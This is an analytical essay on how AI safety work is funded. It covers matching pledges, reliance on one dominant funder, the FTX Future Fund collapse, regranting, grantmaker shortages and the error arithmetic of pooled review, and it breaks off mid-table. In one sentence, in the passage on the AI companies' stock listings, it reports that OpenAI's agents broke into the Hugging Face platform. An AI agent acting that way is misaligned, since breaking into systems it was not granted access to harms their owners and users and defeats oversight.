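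### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund added Matching Pledges in 2025. An applicant can ask for part of its funding as a pledge, which the fund pays only as outside donations come in. The applicant proposes a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* stresses that the pledges are not legally binding.

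In the 2025 round, Tallinn offered 29 groups pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. To claim all of it, the groups would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure would have to raise $9.1 million of that, because they chose a rate of 25 cents from Tallinn for each dollar raised elsewhere. Another 22 groups chose one-for-one matching.

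A low matching rate makes the pledge harder to claim but improves the group's chances in the round. The software estimates how much outside money a pledge will bring in and raises the recommenders' scores accordingly. Suppose a recommender values every dollar to a project at 5, and the group requests $100,000 as a one-for-one pledge. If the software predicts that the group will claim all of it, it counts the $100,000 of outside money too and doubles the score to 10, putting the project ahead of a rival that scored 8. At the 25-cent rate, the same pledge would need $400,000 from other donors, and the software would multiply the score by five. The boost is smaller in practice because recommenders value additional dollars less as a project receives more money, and the group might not claim the full pledge.

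### Does a match bring in new money?

That boost is justified only if the pledge brings in money the project would not have received otherwise. The fund's rules do not require this. A donation counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards. It also counts if the donor has never heard of the pledge. A group that expects $400,000 from its usual supporters can therefore ask for a $100,000 pledge at the 25-cent rate, get a higher score and claim the full amount without finding any new donors.

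Groups with big, reliable supporters are best placed to do this. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million in outside donations to claim its $719,000 match, and it has announced more than $30 million in commitments from several funders, some of which could have counted towards the pledge. The pledge may still have led FAR.AI to work harder to find new donors. Groups can exclude a regular donor from the match, but the rules don't require them to.

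Two large funders can trigger each other's matches. Suppose a group has a one-for-one pledge of $100,000 from Tallinn, and Good Ventures will pay for up to half of the group's budget. Good Ventures gives $100,000 because Tallinn's pledge covers the other half. Tallinn then pays because Good Ventures' gift counts as an outside donation. Each funder could claim to have brought in the other's money, although no new donor gave. The matching rules exclude gifts from anyone who funds the round. They allowed this in 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder, but Good Ventures' money would not count in a round like the one in 2026, which Moskovitz helped fund.

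Even when a match prompts a donation, the donor may be moving money from another group in the same field. If Ann moves $100,000 from one AI safety group to another to get it matched, her money adds nothing to the field's total. Tallinn's $100,000 adds to the total only if he would otherwise have kept it or spent it outside the field. Even if the total doesn't grow, a match can achieve the fund's other goals for the programme, including a wider range of donors for each group.

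Quick uptake of a matching offer is weak evidence that the match increased giving. Fortune (2026) reported that donors claimed a $250,000 match at FarmKind, which raises money to fight factory farming, in less than two days. The campaign raised $2.3 million, and repeat donors later gave another $200,000. People evidently liked the offer, but some of them may have planned to give to animal charities anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could test whether pledges increase giving by choosing groups that want a pledge, offering pledges to a random half of them, and comparing how much each half raises from outside donors.

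### One funder's gaps

The main objection is that if most donors follow one staff's judgement, projects the staff overlook may find no funder. Somewhat more than half of the field's money already passes through Coefficient, so this could happen even if no more donors join it.

Technical AI safety shows the drawback of joining one funder. Coefficient Giving spent $46 million on it in 2024 and has admitted it was slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. Coefficient says it gave $157 million in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already made some grants in the field, and Coefficient said it was glad of that. If that fund's donors had joined Coefficient in 2023 instead, their money would probably have been late too.

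An institution's legal worries can also create gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Parikh said he increasingly limited the grants he would consider to what the centre could handle. Difficult grants included those to individuals and for-profit companies, and some for work close to politics. Donors could not easily have seen which projects he ruled out for this reason.

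Coefficient replies that it can offer the other donors it advises projects that Good Ventures declines, and that Good Ventures has become less restrictive. Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on whether AI systems have moral status, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Coefficient also supports organisations that compete with it for donors. It gave Longview early funding and tells AI safety donors about Longview and Zhang's fund. In 2022 it gave $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants in areas where they knew more.

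These answers only work for gaps that Coefficient knows about. If Good Ventures refuses a project that Coefficient's staff like, they can suggest it to another donor, but they won't do that for a good project they have misjudged themselves. In 2024, staff who undervalued technical AI safety would have given the same poor advice to every donor who asked. Supporting Longview and Zhang's fund is a better answer if those funders reach their own conclusions.

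Keeping several teams may cost little. In the $20 million example, two grantmakers have to learn the field whether they work for one funder or two, so either arrangement costs 4%. Sharing grantmakers stops saving money once each team has about $10 million a year to give, which is enough to keep one grantmaker busy. Larger teams still hear about more projects and spread the cost of legal checks and payments over more grants, so a single funder keeps some advantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between 12% and 4%.

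## The case for keeping funders independent

Having several funding teams is useful only if they make different choices. Decorrelated funding means funding decisions made by people whose views and errors differ from those of the main funders. There are two arguments for it. First, some donors can fund work that a large foundation cannot, even if they agree with the foundation about everything. Second, funders who share a threat model overlook the same projects, whatever legal form their money takes. A rich individual who defers to Coefficient Giving on every question can help fund work that it cannot, but will overlook the same projects.

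### What a foundation's money cannot do

Good Ventures is a private foundation. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20% tax on a foundation's forbidden spending, which includes lobbying and attempts to influence an election, and a 5% tax on any manager who knowingly agrees to it. Individuals face no such tax. Each can give up to $7,000 directly to a campaign and unlimited amounts to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies.

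The rules on lobbying are looser than they sound. The IRS (2004), the American tax agency, explained in a letter that a foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as nobody has agreed to spend the money on lobbying. It may also fund a specific project, up to the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. If a project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, one foundation can give up to $400,000. Two foundations can give $250,000 each and cover the whole project, because neither has to ask where the rest of the money comes from. Foundations can also pay for policy research and contact officials about regulations, since "lobbying" covers only legislation. They cannot fund political campaigns. A foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) must make all reasonable efforts to keep the money from being spent on lobbying, which removes much of the reason to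 choose one.

These limits apply to the foundation but not to its founders. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, on top of about $10 billion in Good Ventures, and reported that the couple's AI work includes policy advocacy and lobbying. Coefficient Giving also makes grants through its own 501(c)(4), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. According to Legis1, that fund filed two lobbying reports under its old name for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 paid to the same firm.

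In *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026), Sophie Kim advises donors to use the freedom that foundations lack. She contrasts the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025 with the more than $105 million that 11 big technology companies spent on federal lobbying. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because those companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Kim found one notable Coefficient grant to a 501(c)(4), $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024, and thinks Coefficient is cautious because it is concerned about its reputation. If she is right, the law explains only part of the gap.

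Donors who switch from a charity to a 501(c)(4) lose their tax deduction. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction on the first $25,000 and saves 35% on the rest, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $658,750, and each of those dollars would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to come out ahead. Kim believes that it would. A commenter replied that some charities campaigning on AI risk are also short of money, and that the line between research and advocacy matters more than the legal form. Kim agreed with much of this but still thought the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4)s.

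Political money can also be hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. Other funders cannot easily coordinate with donors whose names they don't know.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

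In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that its leaders had stretched themselves too thin, that the decision was not a judgement on the grantees' work, and that it hoped other donors would step in.

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours described the effect on AI safety in January 2025. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed four kinds of work that had recently lost Good Ventures' support:

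- A good number of think tanks on the Republican side, the Foundation for American Innovation among them.
- "Post-alignment" questions, which would remain even if AI systems did what people intended. Examples are whether AI can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth.
- Groups in the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
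- Outreach to high-school students, such as the programme Non-Trivial.

Todd also named work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding. This included technical safety nonprofits, nuclear security, political campaigns, and think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear to be under American influence. It also included groups that Coefficient had judged not good enough, such as most of those working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason.

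Moskovitz explained the new policy in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*. He said that energy, attention and political influence run out sooner than money, and that he felt responsible for grantees he had no time to know. He would rather leave some value unrealised than continue that way. Habryka objected that the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a narrower focus, since his own group worked on AI safety and still couldn't get a grant. Moskovitz acknowledged that he had needed to draw the policy broadly. He also hoped that more funders would take on such work, so that more people would share the non-financial burdens.

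Outside money may go further in these areas because groups there have access to so little other funding. Todd guessed that many of them could get at only about a quarter of philanthropic capital. He had been a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, and estimated that the funding bar these groups faced in it, meaning the good per dollar a project must promise to get funded, was 1.5 to 3 times higher. If Good Ventures funds anything above 10 units of good per dollar, a group in a dropped area might need 15 to 30. A new donor in that area can then fund projects just under 15 or 30, while an extra dollar from Good Ventures buys about 10.

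Todd's range is one recommender's impression of one round, and it applies better to groups that Good Ventures dropped than to groups that Coefficient assessed and found too weak. Funding the second kind means going against Coefficient's judgement, but Good Ventures said its exits implied nothing about quality, so a donor who takes over a dropped grantee isn't overruling anyone.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Good Ventures is again open to funding work on AI sentience and some right-of-centre policy groups. In 2026 Moskovitz was the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the groups he had stopped funding two years earlier.

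### How far to trust "2 to 5 times"

Coefficient Giving estimates that outside donors who take its advice do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, a higher estimate than Todd's. Coefficient gives no calculation but cites four reasons: the projects that Good Ventures declines, the matching effect, Coefficient's blind spots and the general shortage of money in the field.

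The last two reasons cannot support the number. A general funding shortage makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable along with everyone else's, so it doesn't raise the ratio between them. Blind spots are projects that Coefficient has missed or misjudged, so it cannot be recommending them to anyone. Only the projects Good Ventures declines and the matching effect could support the number.

One-for-one matching would turn Todd's 1.5 to 3 into Coefficient's 2 to 5, but the two effects rarely apply to the same project. If Good Ventures refuses to fund a group, an outside gift to that group draws no match from Good Ventures, and the donor gets only Todd's 1.5 to 3. A group that attracts the match is one Good Ventures already funds, and whether such groups are 1.5 to 3 times as good as its last grant is a separate question. Reaching the top of Coefficient's range therefore requires either some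 very good matched grantees or some refused projects much better than Todd thought typical.

The estimate is also about donors who take Coefficient's advice, so it supports only the argument about position. These donors' money is separate from Coefficient's, but the same staff pick the projects, so the estimate doesn't measure what a donor achieves by disagreeing with those staff.

### Funders who think alike

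*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) bases its case for independence on differences in worldview. It likens AI safety funding to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, where sellers the buyer rejects have nowhere else to go. It argues that advisers and pooled funds make this worse because donors with distinct theories of what would help end up backing one averaged view. Suppose ten donors have $1 million each. Nine fear AI that escapes human control, and the tenth fears that a small group will use AI to seize power. Acting alone, the tenth donor puts $1 million into work on the second danger. If all ten give their money to an adviser who shares the majority's view, that work may get nothing.

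Grantmakers may also think alike because of how they learn the job. One critic complains that AI safety grantmakers mostly invented their methods themselves or picked them up from each other while rising through the same few philanthropies.

The funders do differ. Tallinn wants to restrict AI development far more than most other large donors do, but his fund is small next to Coefficient. Some individuals go further. *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025) describes one donor's giving towards a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. The year before, the same donor had counted a grant from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, against an AI policy group, because the donor was about 80% confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy. When questioned, the donor softened this to weak or moderate evidence. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then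 pointed out that he had recently recommended a grant to Palisade Research, one of the donor's five favourites. People who reason carefully from very different starting points will still agree on some projects, so a donor who avoids everything the main funder likes is no more independent than one who copies it.

New donors don't necessarily bring new views. Critics fear that the money expected from Anthropic's staff will go to technical research rather than campaigns against AI companies, because people who work at an AI company tend to believe in what it is doing. Donors from one employer could then have much the same blind spots, however many of them there are.

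### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A field can also depend on one source of money even when many people decide how to spend it. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the crypto exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments. About $31 million of that went through regranting, for which the fund had given more than 100 people budgets.

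As FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The bankruptcy estate could also try to reclaim money that grantees had already received. Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to what it had received from FTX in 2022.

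Grantees had made plans around FTX's money. Some people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups, and within months they were competing with many more applicants for roughly as much funding as there had been before FTX, which made grants harder for everyone to get. One observer guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career choices they would regret, though nobody seems to have counted. In a comment on *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening". Another commenter replied that two big funders had never been enough.

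The money now expected from AI companies has a similar weakness. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that about $40 billion a year in new giving depended on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, so independent scrutiny of these companies would depend on how investors valued them. Stan's example was Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is a poor example because Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake, which Forbes India put at about $500 million, is a small part of their wealth. The worry applies better to Anthropic's co-founders, its staff and Tallinn, who could all have less to give in the same week.

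Grantees who hire on the strength of a pledge backed by Anthropic shares may not receive the promised money if the shares fall before the donor sells. This is the same risk FTX's grantees faced, even though Anthropic is a much larger business than FTX ever was and nobody has accused it of stealing customers' deposits.

### Regranting

Regranting lets an organisation fund projects its own staff would not have chosen. Richardson reports in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Manifund gives its AI safety regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000. It looks for grants to early projects that need money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and cases where the regrantor knows the subject unusually well.

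Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a research group that Coefficient later backed on a far larger scale. Richardson claims only that the regrantors funded it first, and that months matter when AI is moving so fast. This is more modest and more believable than claiming that they created Timaeus. If Coefficient would have found the group a year later anyway, their grants gave it a year's head start. Richardson's review also covers regrants that turned out to be a poor fit, which is more than most funders publish about their own choices.

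Todd suggested a similar role for small donors, whom he called "angel donors" after the private investors who back companies at the start. Coefficient is large and short of staff, so it easily misses anything urgent, grants to individuals, and new groups that need less than $250,000. A small donor can fund these and pass the promising ones on. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that large funders could pay rebates to whoever backed a project before them, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund refills its Speculation Grant budgets.

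Regranting makes the choices more independent but leaves the money dependent on whoever provides it. The Future Fund's regrantors lost their budgets in the same week as everyone else. A regrantor spending a foundation's money is also bound by the foundation's legal limits. And funders usually choose regrantors they already know and trust, so the regrantors' views may be fairly close to their own.

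In the comments on Good Ventures' announcement, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. One commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's support for such programmes would have diversified funding for long unless it had given them an irrevocable endowment. Habryka answered that he had wanted help with running costs, to build something that would attract other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear of the discouragement and accepted some of the blame for the lost time.

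### Rejected for a good reason

Donors who act alone may back projects that others turned down for good reason. Another commenter on the same announcement argued that a field with more funders loses the ability to hold back work that damages everyone else in it, citing FTX's rushed grants. Moskovitz thought that reputation was too narrow a concern, and that spreading risky projects over several funders reduces some of the risks. Both points can be right, because when a project embarrasses its funder, it helps that the funder isn't also paying for most of the field, but when a project does real harm, the harm is the same whoever paid. Such harm becomes more likely as the number of independent donors grows, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

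A lone donor also knows less. The donor who favours a ban on superintelligence reviewed 28 groups in 2024 using public information and did not send them drafts, because that would have taken too long. After publication, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute corrected the statement that the institute did not aim its work at policymakers. Several readers pointed out that policy groups often keep their most useful work private. A professional grantmaker would probably have learned both things in one phone call.

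A group that funders turn down often cannot say why. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws in Washington, shut down in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure both to funders setting an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and to the center's own hiring mistakes. A donor who saw only that large funders had declined to rescue the center could not have known how much weight to give each cause.

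Large funders could help other donors interpret their refusals by publishing what they won't fund and why, as *We need unhobbled donors* urges. Good Ventures did part of this by saying that its exits were not a judgment on the grantees, but it never published a full list of the areas it had left. A donor can safely ignore a refusal caused by a legal limit or a shortage of staff time, but should take seriously one based on a former colleague's warning about the founder. Most refusals come without a reason, so it is worth asking the funder privately before donating. The funder may not be able to repeat what a referee said, but it can usually say whether the problem was the subject or the people.

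## Would pooling save scarce time or remove useful second opinions?

Asking a funder why it turned a project down takes up a grantmaker's time, and there are few grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He estimated 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it.

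Manifund's November figures are higher. The thirteen funders they cover have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient, but that includes operations and communications. Coefficient has 43 people working on grants in its AI teams. If most of them investigate grants themselves, the worldwide number of grant investigators is probably now near the top of Hazell's range or above it. These funders expect to give roughly $13 million per member of staff this year.

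### Is staff time the limit?

The clearest evidence that staff shortages limit giving comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that the team had tripled its headcount in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. He thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the smaller team had been leaving good grants unmade, since it would otherwise have had to lower its standards to spend three times as much. But Mendel was recruiting for the team, and it was too early to know how grants less than a year old would turn out. Better AI models were also making technical safety research more productive, so there may have been more good projects to fund.

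By then the team had three grant investigators. Mendel spent most of his time getting better proposals, such as by publishing calls for research or persuading researchers to apply. If his colleagues did the same and all three worked 2,000 hours a year, they had at most 3,000 hours to evaluate $140 million of grants, or about one hour per $47,000.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still said limited staff time was the main thing keeping it from doing more. Its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, though that may only mean a hiring round had ended.

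Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams and posts as lukeprog, made the case most strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Several readers doubted this. Marcus Abramovitch, a reviewer in the grantmaking.ai round, assumed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 on grants, or 28 for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio was not very informative because grantmakers spend so much time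 bringing new people into the field.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary recommenders take a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this works, grantmaking must be easy enough for Coefficient to do more of it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

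Muehlhauser answered that a group Coefficient likes may be short of money because it wants other funders or because further funding would fall below Coefficient's bar. It may also have found new uses for money since its last grant or be waiting in Coefficient's queue, and more staff would help in those two cases. He added that new hires would spend most of their time spotting gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as far as he knew, only responded to applications.

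If Muehlhauser is right, grantmakers are shortest of time for creating projects, and a platform for reviewing applications doesn't create them. Mendel's best example of creating a project began when a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing. Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans, and their talks led to a $1 million grant. The recipients later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving that software is correct. Pooled reviews would help with this kind of work only by freeing grantmakers from reading applications.

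### How many hours pooling saves

Suppose 100 groups each apply to the same five funders, and each funder spends 20 hours on every application. Together the funders spend 10,000 hours. If they pooled their reviews and gave each application to two reviewers, they would spend 4,000. The 6,000 hours saved are about three working years. At Muehlhauser's rate, three new grantmakers would move at least $90 million in their first year, though hours freed in small amounts across five organisations are probably worth less than three new hires.

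The time saved by pooling depends on how many funders each group applies to. If the average group applied to only two of the five, separate funders would also use 4,000 hours and the pool would save no time. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own searches, so they never see many of the applications that reach the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Pooling also saves less time if funders recheck the pool's choices.

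Few funders could spend 20 hours on every application. The grantmaking.ai round made 33 grants from 581 applications, according to Manifund. Its reviewers would have needed 11,620 hours to spend 20 on each application, which at $100 an hour would have cost more than the $1 million they gave away. They screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. UK AISI, the government institute behind the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60.

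Suppose each reviewer spends one hour on every application and another 20 hours on each of the best 30. Five separate funders would then use 3,500 hours, and a pool with two reviewers would use 1,400. Pooling still saves 60% of the time, but that is only 2,100 hours, or about one person's working year.

Quick screening also loses good projects. Alexander's programme funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. He told rejected applicants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that some great ideas went unfunded because the evaluators couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

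Funders can save time without pooling if they investigate less. When a reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring, Hazell replied that the field's grantmakers had already become less demanding over the past year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Five funders who each spend eight hours on an application use 40 hours in total, the same as two pooled reviewers who each spend 20, so part of the choice is between five quick opinions and two careful ones.

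### What pooling does to mistakes

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of good projects and backs 10% of harmful ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. The table compares ways of deciding and shows the hours each would take for 100 applications, at 20 hours per review.

| Who decides | Good project gets nothing | Harmful project gets money | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% | 2,000 |
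| Five separate funders, any of whom can pay | 1% | 41% | 10,000 |
| A pool of two reviewers, either of whom can approve | 16% | 19% | 4,000 |
| A pool of two reviewers who must agree | 64% | 1% | 4,000 |
| Five reviewers, any two of whom must agree | 9% | 8% | 10,000 |

A pool with two reviewers has to choose between missing few good projects and backing few harmful ones. If either reviewer can approve a project, the pool misses 16% of the good projects and backs 19% of the harmful ones. If both must approve, it backs only 1% of the harmful projects but rejects nearly two-thirds of the good ones.

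Whether separate funders do better than the pool depends on how many applications are harmful and how bad they are. Suppose 30 of the 100 are good, 5 are harmful, and the rest would only waste money. On average, five separate funders back 29.7 of the good projects and 2.0 of the harmful ones, while a pool in which either reviewer can approve a project backs 25.2 and 0.95. Separate funding adds about 4.5 good projects and 1.1 harmful ones, which is a net gain unless one harmful project cancels the benefit of more than about four good ones. It also takes 6,000 more hours and wastes more money on the useless projects.

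A rule requiring any two of five reviewers to agree funds fewer bad projects and rejects fewer good ones than a single reviewer would. Five funders could follow this rule while keeping their money and staff separate, if each sought one other funder's support before paying for a project that might do harm. This would preserve the second opinions but take as many hours as fully separate funding.

Coefficient's approval rule resembles a requirement that two reviewers agree, but the person who signs off presumably relies a good deal on the investigator's account of the project. Their judgements are far from independent, so the table overstates both how many good grants the second person blocks and how many bad ones they catch.

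### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% for five separate funders is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that the curse arises even if everyone cares only about the common good. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them badly overestimates the project.

Suppose a project does 1 unit of harm, and each funder's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder wrongly thinks the project worthwhile 16% of the time. At least one of five funders makes this mistake 58% of the time, and at least one of twenty does 97% of the time.

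Funders can correct for this without pooling by raising their own standards. If each of the five pays only for projects it rates above 0.83, instead of above zero, the harmful project again gets money 16% of the time. A project that does 1 unit of good still finds a funder more than 98% of the time, compared with 84% if one funder decided alone. Five funders who allow for the curse therefore do better than one, but each has to turn down some projects it expects to do good, and needs to know roughly how many others could have paid.

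*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a norm that would discourage people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that members of a group could decide together, talk to each other before acting, or defer to the others' beliefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a mild version of this in 2026 by asking nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Each organisation could respond positively, respond negatively or abstain, but the panel could not block a grant.

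*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without others' consent usually does more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. A rule that stops the most optimistic person from doing harm also stops a person who is right when everyone else is wrong.

The unilateralist's curse applies most to projects that one funder can afford and that are hard to undo. A poor research grant mostly wastes money, and the funder can decline to renew it, but nobody can take back a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Expensive projects can have the opposite problem. If a group needs $5 million and no donor will give more than $2 million, it needs at least three donors. If only three are interested, the most pessimistic one decides whether it gets funded.

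The exchange between Alexander and Muehlhauser may contain a real example. Muehlhauser said he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have funded them. Larks, another commenter, suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. Recommenders could then distinguish groups that Coefficient likes but hasn't had time to review from those it has doubts about. This would take a few hours, and the two funders would still decide separately.

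### When reviewers make the same mistakes

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that they all reach the same verdict on some share of projects, perhaps because they heard the same reference or share a threat model, and judge the rest independently.

| Share of projects on which all reviewers think alike | All five miss a good project | Two reviewers both miss it | At least one of five backs a harmful project | Two reviewers both back it |
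|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 16% | 41% | 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 35% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% | 28% | 25% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

If reviewers judge independently, cutting their number from five to two adds 15 percentage points to the chance of missing a good project. The increase is about seven points if they think alike on half of all projects, and zero if they always think alike. A second reviewer is also less likely to catch a harmful project when the two share their mistakes. Pooling therefore loses the least when funders already agree, because the field then gains the least from having several of them.

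AI safety grantmakers probably make many of the same mistakes, because so many of them learned the job at the same few philanthropies. The critic who made this complaint also counted four people with an academic outlook for every political advocate on the main grantmaking teams, and thought this partly explained why research gets more money than advocacy. He had an interest in that conclusion, having run an advocacy group that lost its funding, but a shared background like this would lead several funders to overlook the same advocacy groups.

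A reviewer with different knowledge can add more than another with the same expertise. In the comments on Mendel's post, a colleague wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well. In the same comments, an outside critic complained that most Coefficient grantmakers still lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of the alignment problem, and guessed that one more person who had it could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. A funder can hire such a person on its own, but a pool would give all its members access to that knowledge.

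### How far reviewers of science grants agree

Nobody has measured how often AI safety funders agree on the same applications, but research agencies have studied agreement among their own reviewers for decades. The usual measure is an intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's and 1 when the scores are identical. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation. At the Austrian Science Fund, the values were 0.38 to 0.55 across 23,414 ratings.

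Two reviewers may agree because both recognise a strong proposal or because both make the same mistake. If a score is the proposal's merit plus unrelated errors, the correlation between reviewers' errors can't exceed the correlation between their scores. The American figures would then put the correlation between errors at 0.37 or less. In the table above, that correlation equals the share of projects on which everyone thinks alike, so the 20% row is a closer guide than the 50% row. But AI safety grantmakers often know one another, unlike most science reviewers, so their errors may be more correlated.

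Such low agreement also makes the decisions of a pool with few reviewers noisy. If single scores correlate at 0.3, the average of *n* reviewers correlates with the average of another *n* at 0.3*n*/(1 + 0.3(*n* − 1)), which is 0.46 for pairs and 0.68 for groups of five. Two pools with two reviewers each would therefore choose noticeably different winners from the same applications. An applicant who can apply to only one of them depends more on luck than an applicant who can try both.

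Reviewers appear to disagree most about the best applications, which funders most want to find. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the gap may be arithmetic. If every reviewer approved a random fifth of the applications, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first reviewer's rejections but only 20% of the approvals. Even so, a pool that requires agreement will reject many projects that one competent reviewer would have placed at the top.

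Discussion among reviewers doesn't clearly help. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that in studies of larger panels, discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final scores more reliable, so another panel may still reach a different view. The same paper found very high agreement among reviewers in a large European research programme even before they met, so poor agreement isn't inevitable. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

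Better forms and written scoring criteria could make AI safety reviewers agree more often without making them right more often. *Registered report protocol* notes that some disagreement is useful because reviewers bring different expertise, and it quotes a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance." The critic who counted academics and advocates still wants funders to adopt written criteria, because applicants could then see what reviewers value and challenge it.

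It is also hard to choose reviewers who will disagree usefully. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was linked to reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, among other things. Most of the links they found were small; for example, reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less. A funder that wants independent views can't reliably get them by picking people with different backgrounds, and may learn more by comparing how people scored the same applications in the past.

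### Second opinions in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gives a rough idea of how much reviewers on one AI safety platform differ. Its S-process resembles a pool in which any one recommender can approve a grant, except for a smaller sum that the Synthetic Mean Recommender allocated using the average of all twelve recommenders' scores. The table shows the sources of funding for some of the larger grants, in thousands of dollars.

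| Project | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
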